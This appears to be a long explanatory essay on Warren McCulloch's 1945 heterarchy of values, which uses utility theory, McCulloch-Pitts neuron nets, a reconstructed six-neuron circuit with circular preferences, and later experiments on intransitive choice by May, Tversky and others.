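# McCulloch's heterarchy of values and its challenge to utility-maximizing models

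## Before 1945: utility, preference and feedback circuits

A heterarchy of values is a set of ends whose dominance runs in a circle, so that no end is highest. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch introduced the idea in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), in answer to the old question of whether everything an agent values can be placed on one scale. (An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a rat or a machine.) Soon after the war, McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts traced the question back to money in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. Once people had a common measure for the goods they traded, they could ask whether all values had one. Standard decision theory assumes that a rational agent has such a measure. McCulloch denied this. He argued that some preferences run in circles,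 which no single scale can represent, and that six neurons are enough to produce such a circle.

McCulloch's argument draws on the theory of preference and utility, which came mostly from economics, and on a largely unrelated theory of nerve circuits and feedback, which he helped develop.

### Preference and utility

A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. Philosophers often define it instead as an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy. The economist Paul Samuelson wanted to define preference by choice alone, but according to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, most economists did not follow him. The behavioral definition is still the useful one for McCulloch, because he held that a scientific theory of valuation must start from observed choices,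 and he meant to apply it to circuits, to which attitudes are hard to attribute.

Two conditions on preferences do most of the work. Completeness is the condition that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. (Indifference has to behave the same way, so that "at least as good as" carries along a chain.)

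A lecture in the University of Toronto's *Utility Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to orange juice and orange juice to tea. By transitivity, this person also prefers coffee to tea. If coffee is assigned the number 3, juice 2 and tea 1, the preferred drink in every pair has the higher number. A utility function is an assignment of numbers with this property, in which options the agent is indifferent between get equal numbers. The numbers 30, 2 and −5 would work just as well, because so far only their order matters, so the first set does not mean that coffee is three times as good as tea.

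The same method works for any finite set of options. Each option's score is the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If the agent prefers X to Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as every option counted in Y's score. X's score also counts X itself, which Y's does not, so X scores higher.

Scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as fails when preferences are circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each option is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2, even though the person is not indifferent between any of them. No other utility function can represent these preferences either. As Dehghani (2026) points out in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, a textbook chapter on McCulloch and Pitts, it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which would make U(A) greater than itself.

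Incomplete preferences cause a different problem. Someone might be unable to rank a life as a violinist against a life as a surgeon, and still be unable to rank them after the surgeon's salary rises by ten dollars. This person isn't indifferent between the two lives, because if they were, the extra ten dollars would make them prefer the surgeon's life. But a utility function assigns each life a number, and any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so it would represent the person as either indifferent or preferring one life. The *Tutorial on von Neumann-Morgenstern Theorem* proves that, for a finite set of options, a utility function can represent preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive.

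### What von Neumann and Morgenstern added

Numbers that only rank options are no help when a choice involves chance. Suppose our coffee drinker can have either juice for certain or a coin toss between coffee and tea. If coffee, juice and tea score 3, 2 and 1, the toss has the same average score as juice. If they score 30, 2 and −5, the toss has a higher average, although both sets of scores represent the same preferences.

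Mathematicians had worked on gambles since the seventeenth century. Buchak's *Decision Theory* begins with Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payout in money. By that rule, a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on has infinite value, because each possible payout adds 50 cents to the average. Yet hardly anyone would pay a large sum to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead, which he took to grow with the logarithm of a person's wealth. This gives the gamble a finite value, but it assigns everybody the same utility function and applies only to money.

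The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern overcame both limits. They opened *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by tracing their problems to the search for an exact description of how an individual pursues maximum utility. They started from an agent's choices between gambles and asked what conditions those choices must meet for the agent to count as maximizing average utility.

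Textbooks now usually state four conditions, or axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, extended to cover gambles as well as sure things. The third, continuity, requires that if someone prefers coffee to juice and juice to tea, some gamble between coffee and tea is exactly as good to them as juice. This rules out, for example, an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. The fourth is independence. Suppose two tickets both give a glass of water if a coin lands tails, but on heads one gives juice and the other tea. Someone who prefers juice to tea must prefer the first ticket, because the tickets differ only on heads.

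Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet such axioms has a utility function u for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. The proof also gives a way to find the utilities. If coffee is set at 1 and tea at 0, the utility of juice is the chance of coffee at which the drinker is indifferent between juice for certain and a gamble on coffee or tea. If that chance is 80%, juice has utility 0.8. The coin toss has expected utility 0.5, so the drinker will take the juice.

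These numbers carry more information than 3, 2 and 1 did. One can still change the zero and the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If every number is multiplied by 10 and then increased by 5, juice at 13 still ranks above the coin toss at 10. Other changes can reverse this ranking. Raising each number to the fourth power keeps the drinks in the same order, but juice falls to about 0.41, below the coin toss.

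Later theorists assumed less. In 1954, Leonard Savage considered an agent who is given no probabilities, such as a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into an omelet. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, one can derive both probabilities and utilities from them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom, and *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without it. Transitivity has been much harder to give up, which is partly why the circular preferences McCulloch described are interesting.

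### A description or a standard

The theorem establishes only that a utility function exists if the preferences satisfy the axioms. It doesn't establish that people, rats or machines do satisfy them, which is a question for observation, or that they ought to, which is a question about rationality. Buchak separates a descriptive use of decision theory, mostly in psychology, from a normative one, and adds an interpretive use, which is to infer agents' beliefs and desires from their actions. A single reliable case of circular preference would refute the claim that all agents have utility functions, but not the claim that they should. People defend the latter claim on other grounds, such as the money pump, a series of trades that drains an agent of money.

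The phrase "maximize expected utility" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the agent has a utility function and should act to maximize its expectation, or only that there should be some utility function whose expectation the agent's choices maximize. Buchak notes that obeying the axioms is equivalent only to the second reading. Some theorists think utility corresponds to something real in the mind, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient summary of preferences. On the latter view, an agent can maximize expected utility without anything inside it that resembles a calculation or a number.

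So the economists' theory began with choices and did not describe the machinery that produces them. McCulloch started with the machinery. His 1945 paper names no economist, and its only reference is to a paper on neurons that he had written with Pitts.

### McCulloch, Pitts and the 1943 neuron

McCulloch (1898–1969) studied theology, philosophy, mathematics, psychology and medicine before turning to brain research (Kay, 2001, *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*). At Yale in the 1930s he helped map the circuits of the cortex in cats and monkeys, and in 1941 he moved to the University of Illinois to head its psychiatry department. Around then he met Pitts, a largely self-taught teenage logician, who moved into the McCullochs' house and supplied the mathematics that McCulloch's ideas about nerve nets had lacked.

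McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, reduced the nerve cell to a few assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not; there is no half-firing. It fires only if enough of its excitatory inputs are active at nearly the same time, and that number, the threshold, never changes. A single active inhibitory input prevents it from firing, whatever the excitation. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse, the junction between two neurons, so time advances in equal steps. Finally, the wiring stays fixed. The rule for one neuron fits on a line:

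x(t + 1) = 1 if E(t) ≥ θ and I(t) = 0; otherwise x(t + 1) = 0

E(t) is the number of excitatory inputs firing at time t, I(t) is the number of inhibitory inputs firing, and θ is the threshold. A neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 2 fires one step after both are active, so it computes "A and B." With a threshold of 1, it computes "A or B." If the threshold stays at 1 but B is inhibitory, it computes "A and not B."

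Later accounts tend to omit the veto in the 1943 McCulloch-Pitts neuron, by which a single active inhibitory input prevents firing. In the familiar artificial neuron, each input has a weight, inhibition is a negative weight, and enough excitation can overcome it. Dehghani warns against treating the two rules as the same. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 2, three active excitatory inputs and one active inhibitory input fires if the inhibition subtracts 1, because the total is 2, but stays silent under the 1943 rule. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a net of either kind can always be replaced by one of the other kind, though the replacement may need more cells and a longer delay. The veto is a natural starting point for a theory of choice because it lets one activity shut off another without weighing the two.

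McCulloch and Pitts's theory could be used to describe the behavior of a given net, or to design a net that produces a given behavior. They demonstrated the second use with an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, but only cold if it is held there longer. They first expressed this as logical conditions. The "heat" neuron should fire if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. The "cold" neuron should fire if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. They then designed a net that meets these conditions. McCulloch used the same method in 1945, starting with a pattern of choice instead of an illusion.

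Nets with closed loops were harder to handle. An impulse can circulate in a loop indefinitely, so the net's present activity may depend on an event at some indefinite time in the past. This gives the net a kind of memory without any change in its wiring. Loops also gave McCulloch a way to talk about purpose.

### Feedback and purpose

Scientists in the 1940s distrusted the idea of purpose because explaining an act by its goal seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. The way around this problem came from an attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, judges the project a failure, but it led Wiener to think about systems that act to close the gap between their current state and their goal. He and Bigelow wrote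 up the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in 1943.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define negative feedback in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) as control by the margin of error. Signals from the goal limit output that would otherwise overshoot it. A torpedo that steers toward its target by the signals it picks up is purposeful in this sense. A clock is not, because its hands move toward no final state, and neither is a gun, because it can be fired just as well at random. Purposeful behavior does not require a future cause, since the torpedo turns in response to a present error.

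Rosenblueth and colleagues used a medical case to show that feedback can also go wrong. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may sit quite still until someone asks them to lift a glass of water. Then the hand swings from side to side, more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that overcorrects behaves the same way. In their postwar paper, McCulloch and Pitts described this in terms of gain, the ratio of a disturbance's size after one pass around the loop to its size at the start. If each correction pushes the opposite way, a gain of one half turns an error of 8 into −4, then 2, then −1, until it dies out. With a gain of 1, the error swings between 8 and −8 forever, and with a gain of 2 it grows until something breaks.

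Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purpose was vague, since it counts behavior as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They also wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but then gave a snake's strike as an example of purposeful behavior without feedback, because the strike is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. The two statements are consistent only if seeing the frog before the strike counts as the feedback signal.

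McCulloch and Pitts had reached much the same idea in their own 1943 paper. Near the end they describe systems that respond to the difference between incoming signals and some activity within the net in a way that reduces that difference, and they call such behavior purposive. The reflex seemed to fit this description, since a change in some part of the body sends a signal to the spinal cord, the signal returns to that part, and the response reduces or reverses the change. The governor on a steam engine does the same for speed. By 1945 McCulloch held that a circuit "must be closed for its activity to be purposive," though part of the path may run outside the nervous system, through muscle or the surrounding world. From 1946 he chaired a series of conferences on such mechanisms for the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, and he later recalled that the meetings began chiefly because Wiener and his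 friends had applied feedback to everything from steam engines to human societies.

If purposes are loops, an animal has many of them, each holding or seeking something different, such as a temperature, a blood sugar level or a mate. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that these ends may have no common measure. Sometimes two loops need the same parts of the body for opposite actions, as swallowing and inhaling do, and then one must inhibit the other or the animal dies. A utility function can still exist without a common unit. Coffee and juice have none, and the numbers for them came entirely from the drinker's choices. Loops can be numbered too if they always inhibit one another in a consistent order. To rule out a utility function, McCulloch needed a net whose loops have no such order.

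## 1945: a six-neuron net with circular preferences

McCulloch's five-page heterarchy paper came out in June 1945. He argued against any theory that treats values as "magnitudes of some one kind," and complained that such theories predicted untried choices worse than intuition did. He mentions economics only in a list of three fields that had produced examples of circular preference. Calling the paper a challenge to utility theory is therefore partly a later description, but a fair one, since a utility function is the kind of scale he said could not exist.

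### Dromes and choice

McCulloch started from the reflex. Its impulses enter the spinal cord at the back and leave at the front, so they travel around the circuit in one direction, which physiologists called dromic. McCulloch called a closed feedback circuit that serves one end a drome. It usually runs through the body or the world and back. When a rat smells food, moves toward it and smells it more strongly, the circuit runs from the nose through the brain to the legs, then through the room back to the nose. A circuit that reverberates entirely inside the nervous system is an endrome.

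If dromes had no connections with one another, each would run regardless of the rest. McCulloch used the term "heterodromic" for connections through which one drome excites or inhibits another, and he argued that all coordination of behavior depends on them. Choice depends on the inhibitory ones. Suppose a rat has food on one side and a mate on the other, and goes to the food. The two acts are incompatible, and an observer sees only one of them happen. McCulloch inferred that the rat has a complete circuit for each act and that the food circuit inhibits the mating circuit. In his theory, an animal prefers A to B if A's drome inhibits B's.

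To extend this to many ends, he drew the dromes one inside another, with each dominating all those within it. The drawing has no diallels, his word for places where two connections cross in a net drawn on a flat surface. He called this arrangement a hierarchy, and meant the word in its original church sense. Each drome has its own end, which the organism values for itself, and each end can inhibit all those below it, as a bishop outranks a priest. There is therefore a highest end and a lowest end, and preferences are transitive. He concluded that saying values form a hierarchy means saying they are all magnitudes of one kind.

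McCulloch then denied that they do. He wrote that experimental aesthetics, economics and research on conditioned reflexes had all found circular preferences under constant conditions, but he cited no studies. Later he mentioned rats and his own comparisons of rectangles. He argued that a single instance was enough to show that "for values there can be no common scale." That conclusion is too broad, because one instance shows only that no scale fits that chooser and those options. Another chooser, or the same one faced with different options, may still have a scale.

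McCulloch's alternative is a net of three dromes in which A inhibits B, B inhibits C and C inhibits A. The three links form a circle that is not the path of any drome, and he called such a circle a diadrome. An organism with this net has a heterarchy of values and, he wrote, is "unpredictable from any theory founded on a scale of values."

The word "heterarchy" later took on broader meanings. The neural modeler Michael Arbib, in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, notes that its dictionary meaning is rule by an alien, and that writers on cybernetics came to use it for any structure that looks hierarchical but isn't. *Hierarchy or Heterarchy of Mammalian Circadian Timekeepers?*, a paper on the body's clocks, extends it to systems in which mechanisms control one another. Such mutual control need not involve preferences, so evidence that it is common in the body does not support McCulloch's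 claim about values.

### The net at work

McCulloch presented his net as a drawing and gave no firing rules for it. The following version is a reconstruction that uses the 1943 neuron and has the same number of cells, loops and links. Each option has a sensing neuron, which fires while the option is on offer, and an acting neuron, which makes the animal go for it. Each sensing neuron excites its own acting neuron, which has a threshold of 1, and vetoes the acting neuron of the next option in the circle. If s stands for a sensing neuron and m for an acting one, the rules are:

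mA(t + 1) = sA(t) × [1 − sC(t)]

mB(t + 1) = sB(t) × [1 − sA(t)]

mC(t + 1) = sC(t) × [1 − sB(t)]

So the animal goes for A if A was on offer one step earlier and C was not, and similarly for the others. Any option offered alone gets taken. Offers of two or three work out like this:

| On offer | A's acting neuron | B's acting neuron | C's acting neuron | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | fires | vetoed | silent | A |
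| B and C | silent | fires | vetoed | B |
| C and A | vetoed | silent | fires | C |
| A, B and C | vetoed | vetoed | vetoed | none |

The first three rows show McCulloch's value anomaly. The net has no memory and its wiring never changes, so the circular preferences can't come from a change of taste between offers. Chance plays no part either, so the same pair always gets the same response.

The last row shows that the animal does nothing when all three options are present, because every act is vetoed. A hierarchy doesn't have this problem. If A's sensing neuron vetoes C's acting neuron, instead of the other way around, the animal takes A when all three are present. Arbib likewise describes McCulloch's hierarchical net as producing only the most valued of the available actions, but he describes the circular net only for pairs of options.

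A different circular net makes the same choices between pairs but behaves differently when all three options are on offer. In this net, the acting neurons inhibit one another: A's vetoes B's, B's vetoes C's, and C's vetoes A's. When offered A and B, the net fires both acting neurons for one step and then settles on A. The other pairs work the same way. If A is offered first, and B and C are added once A's acting neuron is firing, the acting neurons fire in the order A; A and C; C; C and B; B; B and A; and then A again. Each option gives way to the one preferred to it, and the net never settles. If all three options arrive at once while the net is at rest, all the acting neurons fire together, then none fire, then all fire again.

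So the three pairwise choices do not determine what the animal does when it has all three options. They would if the animal had a utility function, because it would take the option with the highest utility. A theory of heterarchical choice needs something more, such as a rule for breaking deadlocks, and McCulloch's paper doesn't supply it.

These nets show that a ring of inhibitory links can produce circular choices. In the abstract of his paper, McCulloch also makes the reverse claim, that a diadrome corresponds to the value anomaly. One of his later examples suggests that circular choices don't require such a ring. *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper he read in New York in 1952, describes an imaginary democracy of three people, each of whom prefers himself to the neighbor on his right, and that neighbor to the one on his left. If B sits to the right of A, C to the right of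 B and A to the right of C, then A beats B by two votes to one, because C votes for A. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A. All three voters have transitive preferences, and nobody has a veto over anyone. A brain that compared options by three standards and went with the majority could have circular preferences for the same reason, so circular choices are weak evidence about how a brain is wired.

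### When a utility function exists

Dehghani gives a general version of the proof that no utility function can represent a circular preference. Any finite set of options can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow for each preference from the less preferred option to the more preferred one. A utility function, which assigns numbers that rise along every arrow, exists if and only if the graph has no cycle, meaning that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

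A cycle of any length rules out such numbers for the same reason that a cycle of three does. Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. Then there is at least one option to which the agent prefers nothing. Otherwise one could keep moving to a preferred option and, since the options are finite in number, would eventually return to one already visited, completing a cycle. One can give the unbeaten option the highest number, remove it, and repeat with the rest, using a lower number each time. Everything preferred to an option is numbered before it and so has a higher number.

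This condition is weaker than the one in the theorem about complete and transitive preferences. The person who could not rank the surgeon's life against the violinist's has no cycle, so there are numbers that respect all their preferences, but those numbers also rank the two lives, which the person does not. If the agent has a strict preference between every two options, the two conditions are equivalent, and any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D do. The same reasoning reduces longer cycles to three options, so McCulloch's three-option example is the basic case.

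McCulloch conflated having no scale of values with having no *summum bonum*, or highest good, but an agent can lack the first and still have the second. He wrote that an organism with his net is too rich to have a *summum bonum*. This is true of the six-neuron net, because its only three ends form a circle. If the net had a fourth end, D, whose drome inhibited the other three, D would be preferred to A, B and C, but the circle among those three would still rule out a utility function.

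Dehghani considers the graph theorem the lasting core of the 1945 paper and notes that McCulloch went further by tying circular preference to the surfaces on which a net can be drawn.

### Does a circle need a torus?

According to McCulloch, the hierarchical net needs no diallels on a plane, while the circular net needs one. He wrote that the simplest surface on which the circular net can avoid it is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. This would mean that topology distinguishes heterarchies from hierarchies, but elementary graph theory suggests that it does not.

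Whether lines have to cross depends on which points they join, not on which way the arrows point. In his 1952 paper, McCulloch described the two nets as differing only in the direction of one arrow. In both, A inhibits B and B inhibits C. In the hierarchy, A also inhibits C, while in the heterarchy, C inhibits A. He mentioned neither diallels nor the torus there. If each drome is reduced to a point, both nets are triangles, which have no crossings.

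Dromes are loops rather than points, so the check for crossings must include the individual neurons. The three loops of the reconstructed net can sit at the corners of a triangle, each with its sensing neuron facing the next loop in the circle and its acting neuron facing the previous one. Each inhibitory link then runs straight across the gap between two neighboring loops. The six neurons form a ring, and no lines cross.

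The diallel seems to come from McCulloch's decision to draw the loops one inside another. In a nest of three, the middle loop surrounds the inner one, so any direct link from the innermost loop to the outermost has to cross it, which accounts for the one diallel. Nested loops are like rubber bands around a tube, and joining the ends of the tube to form a torus removes the diallel by making the first band a neighbor of the last. The claim about the torus is therefore reasonable if the loops have to stay nested, but circular preference doesn't require nesting.

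A direct link inward from the outermost loop to the innermost would also cross the middle one. A nested hierarchy can therefore avoid crossings only if the outer drome's influence passes through neurons on the middle loop. McCulloch's drawing of the hierarchy labels some "internuncial neurons," which connect other neurons, but he does not explain in the text what they do.

His figures for larger nets also fit this explanation. For 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 items he gave 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 diallels. These are exactly the numbers of pairs of loops that are not neighbors in a nest. Four nested loops, for example, make six pairs, of which three are neighbors and three are not. He went on to count the most diadromes, D, that d diallels could produce:

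D = 2^(−1/2 + √(1/4 + 2d)) − 1

The formula matches his printed figures of 1, 7, 15 and 31 diadromes for 1, 6, 10 and 15 diallels, but for 3 diallels he printed 4 diadromes and the formula gives 3. If a diadrome is a circle of dominance and each pair of dromes has one link, 3 is correct, since four options can form at most three circles. The formula is too low for five options, because they form 12 circles, not 7, if they stand in a ring and each dominates the next two. McCulloch used the formula only to show that the possibilities are finite even for a human brain, for which he arrived at a limit with some 42,000 digits.

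A more charitable reading makes direction matter. Suppose the drawing has to show rank, with each option on its own horizontal line and every arrow running upward. *Beyond Level Planarity* (Angelini, Da Lozzo and colleagues, 2015) studies drawings of this kind. A cycle can't be drawn this way on a plane, because at least one of its arrows has to go down. It can be drawn on a torus, or on a cylinder lying on its side, where the lines run lengthwise and follow one another around the curve. The paper also shows a graph that meets the condition on a torus but on neither an upright cylinder nor one on its side, although without the condition it can be drawn on a plane with no crossings. But even on this reading, the diallel doesn't need a torus. The downward arrow rules out the plane whether or not any lines cross, which only means that the options have no ranking, and a cylinder on its side is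 enough to draw a circular preference.

Von Goldammer, Paul and Newbury (2003), in *Heterarchy*, also reject the torus as an explanation of heterarchy, but for a different reason. They take "diallel" in its old Greek sense of circular reasoning, and conclude that McCulloch was describing contradictory mental processes that no graph can represent. McCulloch's text counts against this reading, because it explains diallels as "crossovers." Von Goldammer and colleagues also argue that heterarchy can never be found in physics, since physical processes unfold in time and "earlier than" is transitive. But the neurons in the six-neuron net fire in ordinary time order. The circle is in which option is chosen over which, and six electrical relays could reproduce it.

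### "Consistency of a higher order"

McCulloch wrote that circular preferences "demonstrate consistency of a higher order" rather than inconsistency. Consistency here can't mean obeying the axioms of utility theory, because circular preferences violate transitivity. But the net responds to the same pair in the same way every time, and anyone who knows its wiring can predict its choices without error. Its choices are unpredictable only to someone who insists on ranking the options on a scale. In 1952 McCulloch put this more plainly, describing an animal or machine that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A "and does so consistently."

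The word "higher" is harder to justify. The circular net has as many neurons and links as the hierarchical one, and its behavior is no more orderly, arguably less so given what happens when all three options are offered. McCulloch wrote in 1952 that there was no reason to expect either arrangement to have greater survival value, but he gave no argument. Whether others could exploit a circular chooser is a separate question.

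Dehghani reads the phrase as a contrast with random error, which makes it testable. There are eight ways to choose from the three pairs, and two of them are circular, so someone who tosses a coin for each pair will produce a circle a quarter of the time. A single circle is therefore weak evidence for a heterarchy. McCulloch's net would produce the same circle, in the same direction, every time the experimenter repeated the offers.

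## 1950 to the present: machines, experiments and the evidence for circular preference

The obvious way to look for a chooser like McCulloch's net is to repeat the same offers. McCulloch had once done this in an experiment on aesthetics, which he recalled in *Machines That Think and Want* (1950). He showed people three very similar rectangles, two at a time. On average, they preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. A single subject showed the same circular preference. McCulloch threw the data away as inconsistent, but later decided that they showed "consistency of a kind I had not dreamed of."

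The average proves little, because people with different transitive rankings can produce a circle by majority vote, as in McCulloch's imaginary democracy. The single subject's choices are better evidence, but McCulloch didn't report how many times that person compared each pair.

In the same paper he called the common measure of all values a "vain superstition" inherited from Plato, and he called two modern versions of it "fantastic ways to beget a gratuitous headache." One was the economists' indifference curve, a line on a graph that joins combinations of goods a person likes equally well. The other was the attempt to put the drives for food, water and sex on one scale of strength.

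He had a point about the curves, because a full set of them ranks every combination of goods, which is impossible if preferences are circular. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes the first attempt to draw them from a real person's choices. In 1930 the psychologist Louis Thurstone asked a woman to choose among more than 200 imaginary combinations of goods such as hats and shoes. To get a smooth curve, he disregarded some choices that didn't fit. Those choices may have been slips, but disregarding them would also have hidden any circular preferences.

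### Rats and chess-playing machines

In his paper on ethical robots, McCulloch added evidence from animals. He wrote that psychologists had discovered that "say, a hundred male rats", all deprived of food and sex for the same period, will prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. This would be much better evidence than the rectangles, because it involves three separate drives and every animal makes the same choices. But his account is only an anecdote, because he named no psychologist, listed no study of animal choice in his long bibliography, and didn't give the strength of the shock. The word "say" suggests that even the number of rats was illustrative. The strength of the shock matters because a rat that gives up a meal to avoid a strong shock may put up with a weak one to reach a mate, so changing the shock between tests could make its preferences look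 circular.

In the same paper McCulloch extended the argument to machines, mostly ones that play chess. An "ethical" machine learns the rules by playing opponents who quit when it breaks them, a "moral" machine has the rules in its program, and a "virtuous" machine can't break them because of how its parts connect. None of them needs circular preferences. McCulloch describes the ethical machine as wanting to play and "secondarily" to win, which sounds more like a small hierarchy than a heterarchy.

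The archaeologist Carole Crumley later extended the word "heterarchy" from preferences to societies whose parts are unranked or could be ranked in several ways.

### Choosing by several criteria

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May argued that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. He had presented his evidence in Chicago in December 1952, three months after McCulloch's talk on robots.

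May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X ranked first in intelligence, followed by Y and Z; Y ranked first in beauty, followed by Z and X; and Z ranked first in wealth, followed by X and Y. According to Moscati, 17 students, or 27%, chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In each of these choices, the preferred partner ranked higher on two of the three criteria. May concluded that these students were in effect holding a vote among the criteria, an idea he took from the paradox of majority voting. McCulloch's three-person democracy is an example of the same paradox, but he did not apply it to a single mind.

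If the students had tossed a coin for every pair, about 15 of them would have produced a circle, so the total of 17 is unremarkable. The direction of the circles is more informative, because coin tosses would produce each direction about equally often, whereas all 17 ran the way May predicted. Still, each student judged each pair only once and could not express indifference, so May couldn't tell whether anyone's circle would recur.

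Two other early experiments gave transitivity more support. Andreas Papandreou, an economist who later became prime minister of Greece, reported no evidence against it at the same Chicago meeting. He asked 18 students to choose repeatedly between packages of tickets, such as three basketball games and one symphony concert against two of each. In at least 704 of 810 cases, he could not reject a probabilistic version of transitivity. But the packages differed only in their mix of two entertainments, so there was no third criterion that could override the others.

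The sociologist Arnold Rose did check whether circular preferences recurred. He asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and asked them again two months later. He counted 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first set did not recur. Those that did recur involved crimes that the students had earlier judged nearly equal. Rose attributed the circular patterns to carelessness and to random choices between near-equals. The same explanation may apply to McCulloch's rectangles, which were also very similar.

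### A simple rule that produces circles

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce circles that would recur. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer takes the brighter one. Otherwise the employer takes the more experienced one. Suppose there are three applicants:

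| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

A and B differ by only 3 points, so the employer prefers A, who has more experience. For the same reason the employer prefers B to C. But C scores 6 points higher than A, so the employer, still following the same sensible rule, prefers C to A, and the preferences form a circle.

Circular preferences can also arise when a person takes every difference into account. Suppose someone compares two options attribute by attribute, turns each difference into an advantage or a disadvantage, and adds these up. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitivity only if each advantage is proportional to the difference behind it.

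May's marriage partners illustrate this. If each partner gets 3 points for ranking first on a criterion, 2 for second and 1 for third, X leads Y by 1 point in intelligence and 1 in wealth, and trails by 2 in beauty. If an advantage counts in proportion to the point difference, X and Y tie, because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If it counts as the square root of the difference, X wins, because 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same arithmetic. The circle arises because the person compares the partners on each criterion before adding. Totaling each partner's points first would give all three a 6.

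To test his idea, Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. A black sector on a disc showed the chance of winning, so small differences were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize between neighboring gambles and the better chance between gambles far apart in the series. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed to choose this way, and showed them every pair 20 times over five weeks.

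For six of the eight students, the majority choices included a circle. One student chose each gamble over the next one between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the last over the first 85% of the time. Another explained that he went by payoff when the gambles were close and by probability when they were not. Asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

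In a second experiment, with imaginary college applicants, Tversky again screened the students first. About 31% of the trios were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected if the students' underlying preferences were transitive. McCulloch had seen a higher consistency in such patterns, but when Tversky showed one student his circular choices, the student said he must have made a mistake.

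Tversky did not claim to have measured how common circular preferences are, because he had screened the students and designed the options to produce them. Circular preferences also depended on the details of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability.

### Circles or noise

People don't always make the same choice from the same pair, so Tversky counted someone as preferring A to B if they chose A more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), explain how this rule can make transitive preferences look circular. A professor might always meet a student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. If the places, from closest to farthest, are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays,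 then over many weeks she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though each day's ranking is transitive.

There is a limit to how circular such a mixture can look. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B," "B over C" and "C over A." So however often a person's ranking changes,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The professor's total is exactly 2, and McCulloch's net would have a total of 3. For Tversky's student who chose the last gamble over the first in 85% of trials, the total for the first, third and fifth gambles is 2.15. But with 20 trials per pair, the standard error is about 0.17, so the excess over 2 is weak evidence.

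Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of group data, including May's. Twelve exceeded the limit, four of them by a statistically significant margin, no more than expected by chance. They also noted that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown in 1985 that with the right one, only one of his violations was significant. A later Bayesian analysis supported Tversky again, but it did not include mixtures of rankings like the professor's.

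The test is a good answer to anyone who infers circular preferences from majority choices, but a group can pass it even if many of its members have such preferences. Suppose 27% of a group prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as in May's experiment, and the rest are evenly split on every pair. The total is then 0.27 × 3 + 0.73 × 1.5, or about 1.9, which is under the limit.

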